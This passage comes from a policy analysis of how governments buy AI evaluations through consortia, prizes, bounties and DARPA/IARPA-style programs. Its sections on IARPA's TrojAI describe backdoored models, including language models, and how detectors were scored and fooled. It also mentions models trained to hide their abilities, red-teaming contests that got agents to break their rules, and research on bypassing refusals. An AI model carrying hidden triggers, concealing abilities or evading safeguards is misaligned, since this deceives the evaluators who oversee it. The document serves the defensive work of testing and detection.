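Free-riding is also a greater danger in a consortium than in a paid team. NIST publishes its guidance, so organizations that did nothing to write it can still read it. A member that only wants to hear what regulators are thinking can attend the meetings and leave the drafting to others. The members with the strongest reason to do the work are probably the AI developers, who know the most about elicitation and have the most to lose from demanding standards. Independence therefore depends on NIST's staff keeping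 control of the final text.

It is hard to tell how much the consortium contributed, because NIST published the guidance under its own name. The consortium's priorities also changed when the government did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The members had no evaluation contract that would have held the government to its earlier plan. The center has since worked with single partners on the specific jobs described earlier, with Scale on a chemistry benchmark and with OpenMined on research on confidential testing.

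### Public laboratories and joint tests

France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. It coordinates four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, an office that provides technical expertise to regulators. INESIA has no legal status of its own. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

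The government can start work without a tender, and the laboratories have no shareholders who gain from cutting corners. The same is true when small American cities turn to other public agencies. But each laboratory has its own management and budget, so an urgent evaluation has to compete with its other work, and a coordinator who cannot reassign staff can only ask for help.

LNE is also one of Capgemini's partners in the EU's cyber lot, which shows that a public laboratory can be part of a commercial bid. LNE brings experience in assessing whether products meet a standard, while Capgemini and the consulting firm Wavestone work on cybersecurity. The AI Office gets access to a public tester without having to build one, but a flaw in LNE's methods could affect both French and European evaluations.

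Institutes from different countries have also compared their methods directly. Their international network began in November 2024 with a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot examined the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts when answering from a given text.

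The second exercise, in February 2025, showed how testers can disagree even when they start from the same questions. Participants led by Singapore tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The reliability of the grading also varied, both for human reviewers and for the AI models that graded alongside them. The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for graders. Without these, two institutes could report different rates of harmful answers for the same model without knowing whether the model or the grading caused the difference.

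The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' capabilities, so the exercise was closer to a trial of the test methods than a measurement of risk.

Joint tests like these are a cheap way to improve reproducibility, because each institute contributes its own staff and all can use the lessons. But they are too slow to inform a particular release and do little to check elicitation. A paid consortium could still use the approach. Before placing its first urgent order, the AI Office could give two consortium members the same model and questions, have them grade the answers separately, and settle any differences while there is time to rewrite the instructions.

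## Prizes, contests and bounties

A buyer that pays for results doesn't have to decide in advance who is most likely to produce them. It announces what it wants and what it will pay, and anyone who qualifies can try. A prize rewards the best entry or the first to reach a target, while a bounty pays a set amount for each valid finding. Suppliers bear the cost of failure, so the buyer doesn't need to know how hard they worked.

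The buyer needs to define success and be able to check it. Because the buyer can verify only successes, by rerunning them, contests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. They give entrants a strong reason to draw out everything a model can do, but pay them only if they find something.

### The cost of twenty attempts

Suppose a government offers one prize for finding a particular flaw in a model's safeguards. Twenty people enter, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time.

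If several people succeed, the government draws lots. Each entrant has about a 4.4% chance of winning (88%/20), so someone who spends £1,000 on the attempt needs a prize of about £23,000 to break even on average. The government has an 88% chance of paying the prize, so its expected cost is £20,000, the same as the 20 entrants' total spending. It therefore still pays for the failed attempts, through the size of the prize.

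The government could instead hire the same people one at a time for £1,000 each and stop at the first success. This would give the same 88% chance of success for less money, about £8,800 on average for about 8.8 attempts. But the search could take up to 20 times as long, and people who are paid whether or not they succeed might not try very hard. A contest makes more sense when time is short or the buyer cannot judge effort.

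These figures assume that the entrants' failures are unrelated. If the 20 entrants use only five methods between them, and everyone using the same method gets the same result, the chance of finding the flaw drops to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each entrant's chance of winning is then about 2%, and the prize has to rise to about £49,000. If all 20 copy one published method, the government is no more likely to find the flaw than if it hired one person. It could encourage variety by recruiting entrants from different fields, or by paying extra for a flaw that nobody else reports.

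### How many people to invite

Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) explains how a contest can get around the problem of non-contractible quality. A buyer that promised a bonus for good work could later deny that the work was good and keep the money. If it instead promises a fixed prize for the best entry, it has to pay someone, so it saves nothing by choosing the wrong winner. The buyer still has to be able to tell which entry is best.

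In Taylor's model, free entry is a mistake because each researcher does less work as the number of contestants grows. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) finds that in a large class of contests the buyer does best to invite only two suppliers, let them do the research, and have each name the prize it wants. For example, a supplier that asks £300,000 for a test worth £500,000 to the buyer would lose to one that asks £150,000 for a test worth £400,000. If one supplier is clearly stronger, the buyer should handicap it, because otherwise the weaker one may give up and the stronger one would then have no need to try.

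Extra entrants may reduce effort, but each is also another chance of an unusually good idea. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, modeled both effects together. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, then measured them with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their code. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly with one another. Room sizes varied, partly because some people who had signed up did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, in 9,661 contests over 645 problems.

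Each extra entrant lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The top score, which matters more to a buyer, hardly changed overall, but the effect depended on the type of problem. When a problem belonged to a single field and had a standard solution, each extra entrant lowered the top score by about 5.5 points, so going from 15 to 20 entrants would lower it by about 27. When a problem combined several fields, each extra entrant raised the top score by about 2.2 points, and the same increase in entrants would raise it by about 11.

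On this evidence, an institute should invite a few good writers if it wants more virology questions in a familiar format, and let many people enter if it wants to find dangers it has overlooked. The effects are small, though, and an automatically scored 75-minute puzzle is much simpler than an AI evaluation. More competition may also affect entrants differently, since Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found in 755 contests that most entrants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

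Money may also matter less than the example of the 20 entrants suggests. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered cash, and its managers saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Programmers cared about their public ratings, which some large technology companies encouraged job applicants to get. A government that keeps its evaluations secret can't offer this kind of recognition, so it would probably have to pay more.

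### Rewarding inventors with contracts

The firm that invents a good test may not be the cheapest one to run it on model after model. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) concludes that the buyer should rely on a cash prize for the inventor, with a separate competition for the follow-on work, only if it knows what that work would cost each firm. Otherwise, it should first reward the inventor with an advantage in the competition for the follow-on contract, and add cash only for an especially valuable invention.

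Suppose an inventor bids against one rival, and each has costs that could be anything from £100,000 to £200,000. The institute picks the lower bid and pays the winner what the loser asked for. If it gives the inventor a £10,000 credit, both in comparing the bids and in setting the payment, the inventor's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%, and its expected profit rises by about £5,500. The institute's expected bill rises by only about £1,400, because most of the inventor's gain comes out of the rival's profit. A cash prize worth as much to the inventor would cost the institute the full £5,500.

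A very large bidding credit would be wasteful, since the inventor could win even if its costs were much higher than its rivals'. Che and colleagues would make the credit depend on the invention's value, and would put the inventor at a disadvantage if that value were low. Che and colleagues would still favor the inventor if the buyer couldn't make the credit depend on value. Chile and South Korea already give bidding credits to firms that propose innovative projects without being asked.

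A follow-on contract may also lead to better elicitation, because the inventor has already seen how models fail the test and may know which failures better tools would fix. But the inventor has an interest in making the test look important, so someone else should help interpret the results.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and the top seven won $2 million each at the semifinal in August 2024 (DARPA, 2024). A year later, the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Prizes in the two rounds totaled $22.5 million, about twice the value of the EU AI Office's tender.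 The agencies then added $1.4 million to help teams get the technology into critical infrastructure.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final in *SoK*, using the official database, the teams' code, and discussions with the organizers and all seven finalists. The authors include members of the winning team and of the company that organized the contest. They report that the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models. The organizers planted 63 flaws in the scored software. They based most of these on past flaws but wrote them by hand so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

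Teams could submit four kinds of evidence:

| Submission | Points | What the organizers could check |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 | Whether the program crashes or misbehaves when it receives the input |
| A repair | 3 to 6 | Whether the known inputs still trigger the flaw and the program still works |
| A verdict on a reported flaw | 0.5 to 1 | Whether the verdict matches the known answer |
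| A bundle linking these items | −7 to 7 | Whether all the items concern the same flaw |

Teams lost up to half the points for a submission if they sent it late, and they also lost points for inaccuracy. The inaccuracy penalty decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty but finished third, 8.7 points behind, after it. Trail of Bits (2025) had guessed that accuracy decided second place before the organizers released the data.

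Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total to 63. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses the old total, so its rates are lower, at 77% found and 61% repaired.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, with 11 repaired. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten software projects, with 12 repaired. These discoveries may be more useful than the planted ones, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained. The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could count what each team missed as well as what it found, and every team took the same test. IARPA's forecasting tournament had a similar advantage because events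 eventually settled the questions.

Success on planted flaws depends on how hard the organizers made them. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, an automated method that runs a program on many varied inputs. Under laboratory conditions it found 34 of the 63 flaws, so finding more than half of them didn't require AI.

The contest also tested elicitation, because teams had to get as much as they could out of commercial models. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents inputs that triggered each flaw and compared their repairs with the finalists'. The simpler agents repaired 36 flaws between them. The finalists repaired 27 of these and 16 others. They failed to repair the remaining nine of the 36 for reasons such as not finding the flaw or running out of time. Better tools brought out more of the models' ability, but the finalists' results still understated what the models could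 do.

The final scores are a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals fell behind partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A buyer that wants to know which elicitation method works best would need to separate the effect of the method from that of the engineering around it.

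Repairs were harder to judge than discoveries. Among the simpler agents' repairs that passed every automatic check, experts found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Between 16% and 21% of the top two teams' repairs were also wrong. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers reviewed submitted repairs by hand after the contest. A buyer that relied on automatic checks alone would have paid for many bad repairs, even in software security, where success is unusually easy to define.

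DARPA's figure of about $152 per task makes the results sound cheaper than they were. DARPA apparently divided about $359,000 of spending on computing and AI models by the number of successful submissions of any kind. That implies around 2,400 successes, but the teams found fewer than 80 distinct flaws, so many must have been repeats. One team's system produced more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. Computing and AI models cost about $4,500 per distinct flaw, excluding the prizes, the teams' labor and the organizers' own costs.

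The organizers also needed time to get the rules right. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for repairing a flaw only if it had found the flaw itself. This was unfair to systems that were better at repairing than finding, and the final dropped the rule. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, the organizers held three unscored rounds before the scored one and required finalists to publish their systems as open source. Other people can now reuse and test them, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems need far more computing than most individual developers or small teams can afford.

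### UK AISI's bounty and evaluation fund

In late 2024 UK AISI used a bounty to buy evaluations. It wanted tests of whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted agent scaffolds, the tools and prompts that help a model carry out long tasks. Scaffolds suit a bounty because the institute can test each one by running the same model with and without it and comparing how many tasks the model completes.

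The bounty had two stages. Applicants first submitted a design, and AISI extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected. The institute's technical staff reviewed the designs and gave feedback. People who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing and had to submit their work by 15 March 2025. A successful task would usually earn £3,000 to £15,000, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development.

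Selecting designs first avoids a lot of wasted work. If 20 people each spend five hours on a design and 40 hours building it, they spend 900 hours in total. If the institute lets only the best five build, the total is 300 hours. Like the EU AI Office's workshops, this stage also gives staff a chance to catch a poor threat model early. Because the payment depended partly on development time, the bounty paid partly for results and partly for work.

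At about the same time, the institute hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The contract was titled "AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration" (Stotles), and its purpose was to "massively increase" the number of evaluations the institute had. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's website for contract notices, the contract was worth £2.3 million and ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. It ended 16 days after the final deadline for bounty submissions.

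The fund therefore probably paid for the bounty, although neither the notice nor the bounty announcement mentions the other. It may also have paid for research on whether models refuse harmful requests and how people get around those refusals, which the notice also covers. If all the money had gone to bounty payments at the usual rates, it would have paid for about 150 to 770 tasks. UK AISI does not appear to have published how many people entered, how much it paid them or which of their tests it later used. The bounty's design is sensible to copy, but the available information doesn't show whether it produced good evaluations.

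### Crowds testing chatbots and safeguards

The Pentagon has tried using crowds to find problems in AI systems. In early 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) offered cash to members of the public for finding bias in an open-source chatbot. In a later CDAO pilot on military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models for summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. In January 2025 CDAO reported more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, and planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future products.

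That is about four findings per person, but the count does not show how many were duplicates or how many would have harmed a patient. The planned datasets are probably more valuable than the findings, because the Pentagon could reuse them on other models. Recruiting people who do the relevant work also improves validity. A doctor is more likely than a security researcher to notice that a summary omits a dangerous drug interaction.

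UK AISI supported a larger contest on the safeguards of AI agents. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it, announced in April 2025 that US AISI had joined UK AISI as a judge. The judges assessed failures such as bypassed instructions and potential misuse, as well as refusals of harmless requests. The organizers later reported about 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, more than 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules.

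The success rate was a little over 3%, but this is not each agent's chance of failing in ordinary use, because participants were trying to make the agents fail and could learn from each attempt. The results are better evidence that the safeguards could fail, and they give developers a large collection of failures to study. A fair comparison between two agents would require the same people to spend the same effort on each.

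### When nobody finds a flaw

If all 20 entrants in the earlier example fail, officials who had thought the flaw was as likely as not to exist should lower their estimate from 50% to about 11%. If the entrants used only five methods between them, the estimate should fall only to about 37%. Officials usually won't know which figure is closer, because people who win nothing have little reason to explain what they tried. The government could pay every entrant a small fee for a complete record of their attempts, though it would then be back to paying for work.

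When a contest turns up flaws, the overlap between entrants' findings can help estimate how many remain. Say one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it found about half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 of them, which leaves about five. But this estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

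Secrecy is another obstacle, because a developer is unlikely to let hundreds of strangers use an unreleased model, especially with its safeguards removed. In biology or chemistry, a successful entry might contain dangerous information. A government could limit the contest to a few vetted specialists. The results of Taylor and of Che and Gale suggest that this need not weaken the contest, but the government would lose the wide search that makes an open contest attractive.

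Timing limits contests too. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years, and UK AISI's bounty gave entrants several months to design and build their tests. Neither would fit in the 30-day American access period. People are also less likely to build specialized tools for a single model if their chance of winning is small. An institute could instead run contests between model releases to collect new tests and scaffolds, then have its own staff or a contractor use them on the next model. After the release, it could offer a public bounty for finding whatever the evaluators missed.

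## Research programs run on the DARPA and IARPA model

A research program pays several teams from the start, tests them against one another as they work, and can stop paying those that fall behind. In a contest, by contrast, entrants who fail bear their own costs. DARPA, the US defense research agency, has run programs this way for decades, and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, takes much the same approach. Two IARPA programs are closely relevant to AI evaluations. TrojAI measured how well teams could find hidden flaws in AI models, and ACE measured how well they could forecast world events.

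### The parts of a program

Each program has a manager, usually an outside expert whom the agency hires for a few years. ARPA-E, an energy research agency modeled on DARPA, gives its program directors renewable three-year terms. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. According to Goldstein (2020), they write the call for proposals, choose among the proposals and then manage the work.

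The call describes a problem and lets applicants choose the method. Several teams start work at once. At the end of each phase, the manager makes a "go/no-go" decision about each team, so a team that won the first contract still has to compete for the next one.

IARPA also pays separately for test and evaluation (T&E). Other organizations build the tests, keep part of them secret from the research teams, and score the results. Their funding doesn't depend on which team does best, and no team can pick a test that suits its own method. But the T&E organizations work for the program manager, who wants the program to succeed. This makes them less independent than the Pentagon's operational test office, which is not part of the programs it assesses.

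### TrojAI's hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or "trojan", is behavior that someone trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An ordinary test would miss this backdoor unless it happened to include the patch.

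IARPA called for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. Research teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, most of them with university partners, wrote software that examines a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. The teams had to assume that somebody else had trained the model, as a government usually must. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of models and to trying to remove backdoors as well as find them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, gives the full account.

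NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon shared the testing for TrojAI. They planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which models had them. They built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, compared with the five given to testers in UK AISI's exercise on models that hide their abilities. They had another 28,235 left over that were either spare or not good enough to use.

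NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial trial. The early ones used image classifiers, and later ones moved to other kinds of models:

| Type of model | Rounds | First round | Models built | Models in each secret test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | June 2020 | 6,790 | 24 to 288 |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | March 2021 | 6,882 | 240 to 504 |
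| Object detection | 2 | July 2022 | 918 | 144 to 185 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | December 2022 | 2,568 | 48 to 462 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | July 2023 | 1,912 | 48 to 296 |
| Large language models | 3 | April 2024 | 194 | 12 to 136 |

In most rounds the testers divided the models into three sets. They published one for training and kept the other two private, one for scoring and one, the "holdout", to check whether teams had tuned their software to the scoring set.

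Teams uploaded their software in a container, a single file with everything the program needs to run. NIST ran it on the secret models, using a machine with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. If teams had received the models, they could have inspected them by hand, and the scores would have reflected that work as well as the software. But research code often needs its author to keep it running, so NIST supplied a template and a separate server where teams could try out a container on a few public models before the real test.

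Sealed software also made repeat testing easy. Taylor Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the program, announced at the start of the third round that NIST had already run every container still in its shared folder on the new test set. A government could likewise run last year's evaluation tools on this year's models to see quickly which ones still work.

Outsiders could submit software too, although Reese and colleagues had hoped for more involvement from other researchers than they got.

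### What TrojAI's scores measured

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy. If the software gives the right answer a probability p, its penalty is −ln(p), and its score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Software that always answers 50% scores 0.693, and the pass mark in the first round was half that, 0.3465. According to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the best submission, from the team IceTorch, scored 0.225 on the holdout set, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. Perspecta scored 0.281, so the gap between the two was smaller than the margin of error, even with 100 models in the holdout set.

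Cross-entropy penalized confident mistakes so heavily that two equally accurate detectors could get different results. Suppose each judges nine models out of ten correctly and gets the same one wrong. If the first is 99% sure of every verdict and the second is 90% sure, the first scores 0.47 and fails, while the second scores 0.33 and passes. Teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The change is sensible for comparing research methods, but an official deciding whether to trust a particular model still needs accurate probabilities, which ROC-AUC doesn't check.

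In the rounds on removing backdoors, the testers scored each method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's accuracy it kept. A method that eliminates 90% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy scores 0.81, the same as one that eliminates 81% and keeps all of the accuracy. A buyer might strongly prefer one of these methods, and Reese and colleagues leave it to users to set their own limits.

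When the testers ran image detectors from three rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did badly. Software from Arm's team did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth, while the Perspecta group's submissions generalized more widely with each round. The testers also compared scores on the three sets of models in the fourth round. Detectors often did better on the public training models than on the secret ones, but no better on the secret test set than on the holdout. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which gave them many chances to learn the test set from their scores, but it seems they hadn't. This is good evidence that sequestered test sets can stay valid under repeated use, at least when the test-takers see little more than a score.

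Making the tests valid was harder, because a detector could respond to ordinary training flaws instead of sabotage. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, and even a well-trained one may have learned a shortcut, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a backdoor. The testers tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool, which reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

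How the testers built a model also affected how hard its backdoor was to find. Models trained from scratch had widely different weights (internal numbers), but when the testers altered copies of one public model, a detector could look for what had changed, which Reese and colleagues say made the problem significantly easier. Every round on large language models used altered copies because training the models from scratch would have cost too much.

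That may help explain why four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 in the first of those rounds, in April 2024. The test set had only 12 models, and a detector that is right 90% of the time would judge all 12 correctly about 28% of the time. The testers had also included only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time.

The Software Engineering Institute then picked 12 of the rejected models, whose backdoors worked less reliably. On these, the results of the four previously perfect detectors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The same experiment on an earlier round, in which models answered questions about a text, lowered the typical ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. The original scores could not have shown which round's detectors would still work on less reliable backdoors. Such backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times.

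The program narrowed the field to two main methods. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with. The second, trigger inversion, works backward to reconstruct the trigger. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Neither method transferred from images to text without substantial extra work. Combining detectors from different teams improved test scores more than combining several from one team, though the benefit on holdout models varied. This is a reason to fund several teams even when one is ahead.

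Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models unsolved. The triggers in the April 2024 round were fixed phrases, whereas newer attacks can be triggered by a topic or by the direction a conversation takes. A government that bought a detector because of its TrojAI score would get less protection than it might expect from that score.

### Common questions in the ACE tournament

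IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams gave probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. A control group, whose forecasts IARPA simply combined, answered the same questions over the same period. The teams could recruit anyone, train their forecasters, and weight their answers in any way.

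IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this adds up the squared errors on both answers, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens (0.2² + 0.2²) and 1.28 if it doesn't (0.8² + 0.8²). Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.42 from saying so and 0.60 from claiming to be certain.

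The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders. The project also beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. After two years, IARPA continued with the Good Judgment Project alone.

This decision was defensible because the teams answered the same questions. Some questions are much harder than others, so teams that answered different ones would get different scores for reasons unrelated to skill. Suppose difficulty typically moves the score on a question by 0.4, a team's own luck moves it by 0.1, and one team is truly better by 0.05. If each team answers 100 different questions, the typical error in comparing them is about 0.058, which is larger than the true gap. If both answer the same 100, the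 difficulty cancels out and the error falls to about 0.014. Matching that precision with different questions would take about 1,700 per team.

Dropping teams can free a lot of money. If five teams each cost $2 million a year, funding them all for four years costs $40 million. Keeping only one after the second year reduces that to $24 million. But a dropped team's method might have improved later, or might have worked better than the winner's on some questions. In ACE, one team led by a wide margin. TrojAI had less reason to choose a single winner, because different methods suited different models.

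An AI institute rarely has such a comparison. If one supplier tests a model for hacking in March and another tests a newer model in June, the institute learns little from their results about which supplier is better. It would need to give both suppliers the same model, access period and computing budget, and it would need to know the right answer. Nobody knows that in advance for a new frontier model, whereas in ACE later events revealed it and in TrojAI the testers planted it.

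### How much the program manager adds

The best figures on what program managers do come from energy research, because ARPA-E has opened its records to researchers. In most public funding, staff choose projects and then largely leave them alone. ARPA-E's program directors review each project every quarter, rate it green, yellow or red, and can change its milestones, budget or length.

ARPA-E often changes its projects but rarely ends them early. Of 440 completed projects that the National Academies examined, it ended 25 early, or about 6%. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the records omit changes within a milestone. Budgets grew by an average of $0.2 million on an average award of $2.3 million, and projects ran half a year longer than planned. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E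 made these changes more in response to poor performance than to good performance.

A rigid rule would probably have wrongly ended some projects. A project rated red one quarter had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next, and some projects rated red for several quarters in a row still reached their planned end. This flexibility would be valuable for evaluation research because a new model can suddenly make a milestone pointless.

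Program directors also use their own judgment in choosing projects. About 49% of the projects they funded would not have been funded if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by reviewers' scores alone. Among proposals with the same average score, directors favored those on which reviewers disagreed. In a separate paper, Goldstein and Kearney report that directors also seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative", with no significant loss in short-term performance.

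This evidence does not show that active management produces better research. Managers step in when a project is in trouble, so comparing changed and unchanged projects mostly compares troubled projects with healthy ones. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce results than others that ended up about the same size. The managers may have correctly spotted weak projects, or the cuts may have done the damage. ARPA-E had no control group, so it is unclear which. The directors who manage projects rate them too, which makes the ratings a doubtful measure of success. The evidence is also less varied than it looks, because Goldstein and Kearney carried out the analysis for the National Academies as well, using the same agency's records.

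Directors' short terms seem to do less harm than one might expect. About 70% of projects changed directors at least once, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and early termination or a project's final rating. But new directors spend their first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects while they design their own program. In AI, that is long enough for a test specification to go badly out of date.

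In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney recommend the model for research with a clear mission, on technologies early in their development, in fields where the existing system of innovation works poorly. Much of the science of AI evaluation meets this description. Elicitation, for example, has no settled methods, and private buyers have limited reason to pay for better ones. Running an established test on the latest AI system doesn't fit, because it needs speed and consistency more than new ideas.

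### From a research program to a verdict on one model

TrojAI held its first round 16 months after IARPA announced the program. Meta released its LLaMA models, which made work on large language models possible, in February 2023, and TrojAI first used large language models in a round 14 months later. An institute with 30 days of access to an unreleased model cannot commission work that takes this long.

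A government can reuse what an earlier program produced. A TrojAI container takes a model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. The government can run the container without a new contract or help from the people who wrote it. For its official rounds, TrojAI required software that could be retrained on a new population of models, so that it would remain useful afterward.

A similar program could tackle elicitation, the quality that is hardest to write into a contract. A T&E team would train models to conceal abilities, give several research teams the same public examples and computing budget, and run their tools on a secret set of models. The T&E team would score each tool by how much hidden ability it brought out. Buyers could then choose elicitation tools by measured results instead of vendors' résumés. TrojAI also shows how such a score could mislead, so the test set would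 need both weakly and strongly hidden abilities, and some models built in ways the research teams had never seen.

Model access and size would be obstacles. TrojAI's detectors need a copy of the model itself, which a developer may not want to hand over before release. The agency could ask the developer to run the sealed container on its own computers, but would then need a way to confirm that the developer had run it on the right model. The largest TrojAI models had about nine billion parameters. Frontier models are far too large for NIST's original test machines, which gave each submission a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory.

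DARPA has since started programs on both the theory and the practice of assessing AI. AI Quantified (AIQ), announced in 2024, seeks mathematical methods that could guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. It separates work on the theory from work on evaluating models. If it succeeds, it could help buyers check that a model lacks some ability, which is the claim they find hardest to verify. SABER, announced in 2025, is more practical and aims to build an exemplary AI red team for the military, with the tools and skills to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. SABER is closer to what an AI institute needs, because a team that has practiced on one system can move on to the next. Its value will depend on whether somebody keeps funding the team after the program ends.

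TrojAI gives some idea of what survives after a program ends. Its four testing organizations are permanent, so their staff didn't have to disperse, though the program no longer pays them to work together. The test software is open source. Under the terms on the program's *License* page, NIST staff can keep using submitted containers for internal experiments and to design later rounds. NIST has also published the leftover models, but warns on its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page that they may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

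TrojAI's tests will become outdated. The program did not cover reasoning models or AI agents, and Reese and colleagues admit they feel it "is ending too soon". They advise organizations to set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. Someone also has to replace the hardware, build new backdoored models and rerun the old detectors on them. NIST ran TrojAI's tests and houses the US government's AI evaluation center, so it may be the natural choice to do this work, but it would need a separate budget.

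## What defense test and evaluation shows

The Pentagon tested weapons for decades before anyone evaluated a frontier AI model. It divides the work among the contractor that builds a weapon, the military units that try it out, a small office that oversees those units, and nonprofit research centers that analyze the data. Its records are some of the best evidence on what independent testers find after a builder has done its own testing, but weapons differ from AI models in ways that limit the comparison.

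### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing helps engineers improve a system while they can still change the design. The program office (the officials buying the system) does most of it with the contractor. In operational testing, which comes later, military units separate from the program use the system against a realistic enemy, with ordinary soldiers instead of hand-picked crews. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work. DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost, It Pays* (2011) compares developmental testing to a progress report and operational testing to the grade in an open-book exam. The open-book format probably does little harm when testing a radar, but AI evaluations often need secret questions.

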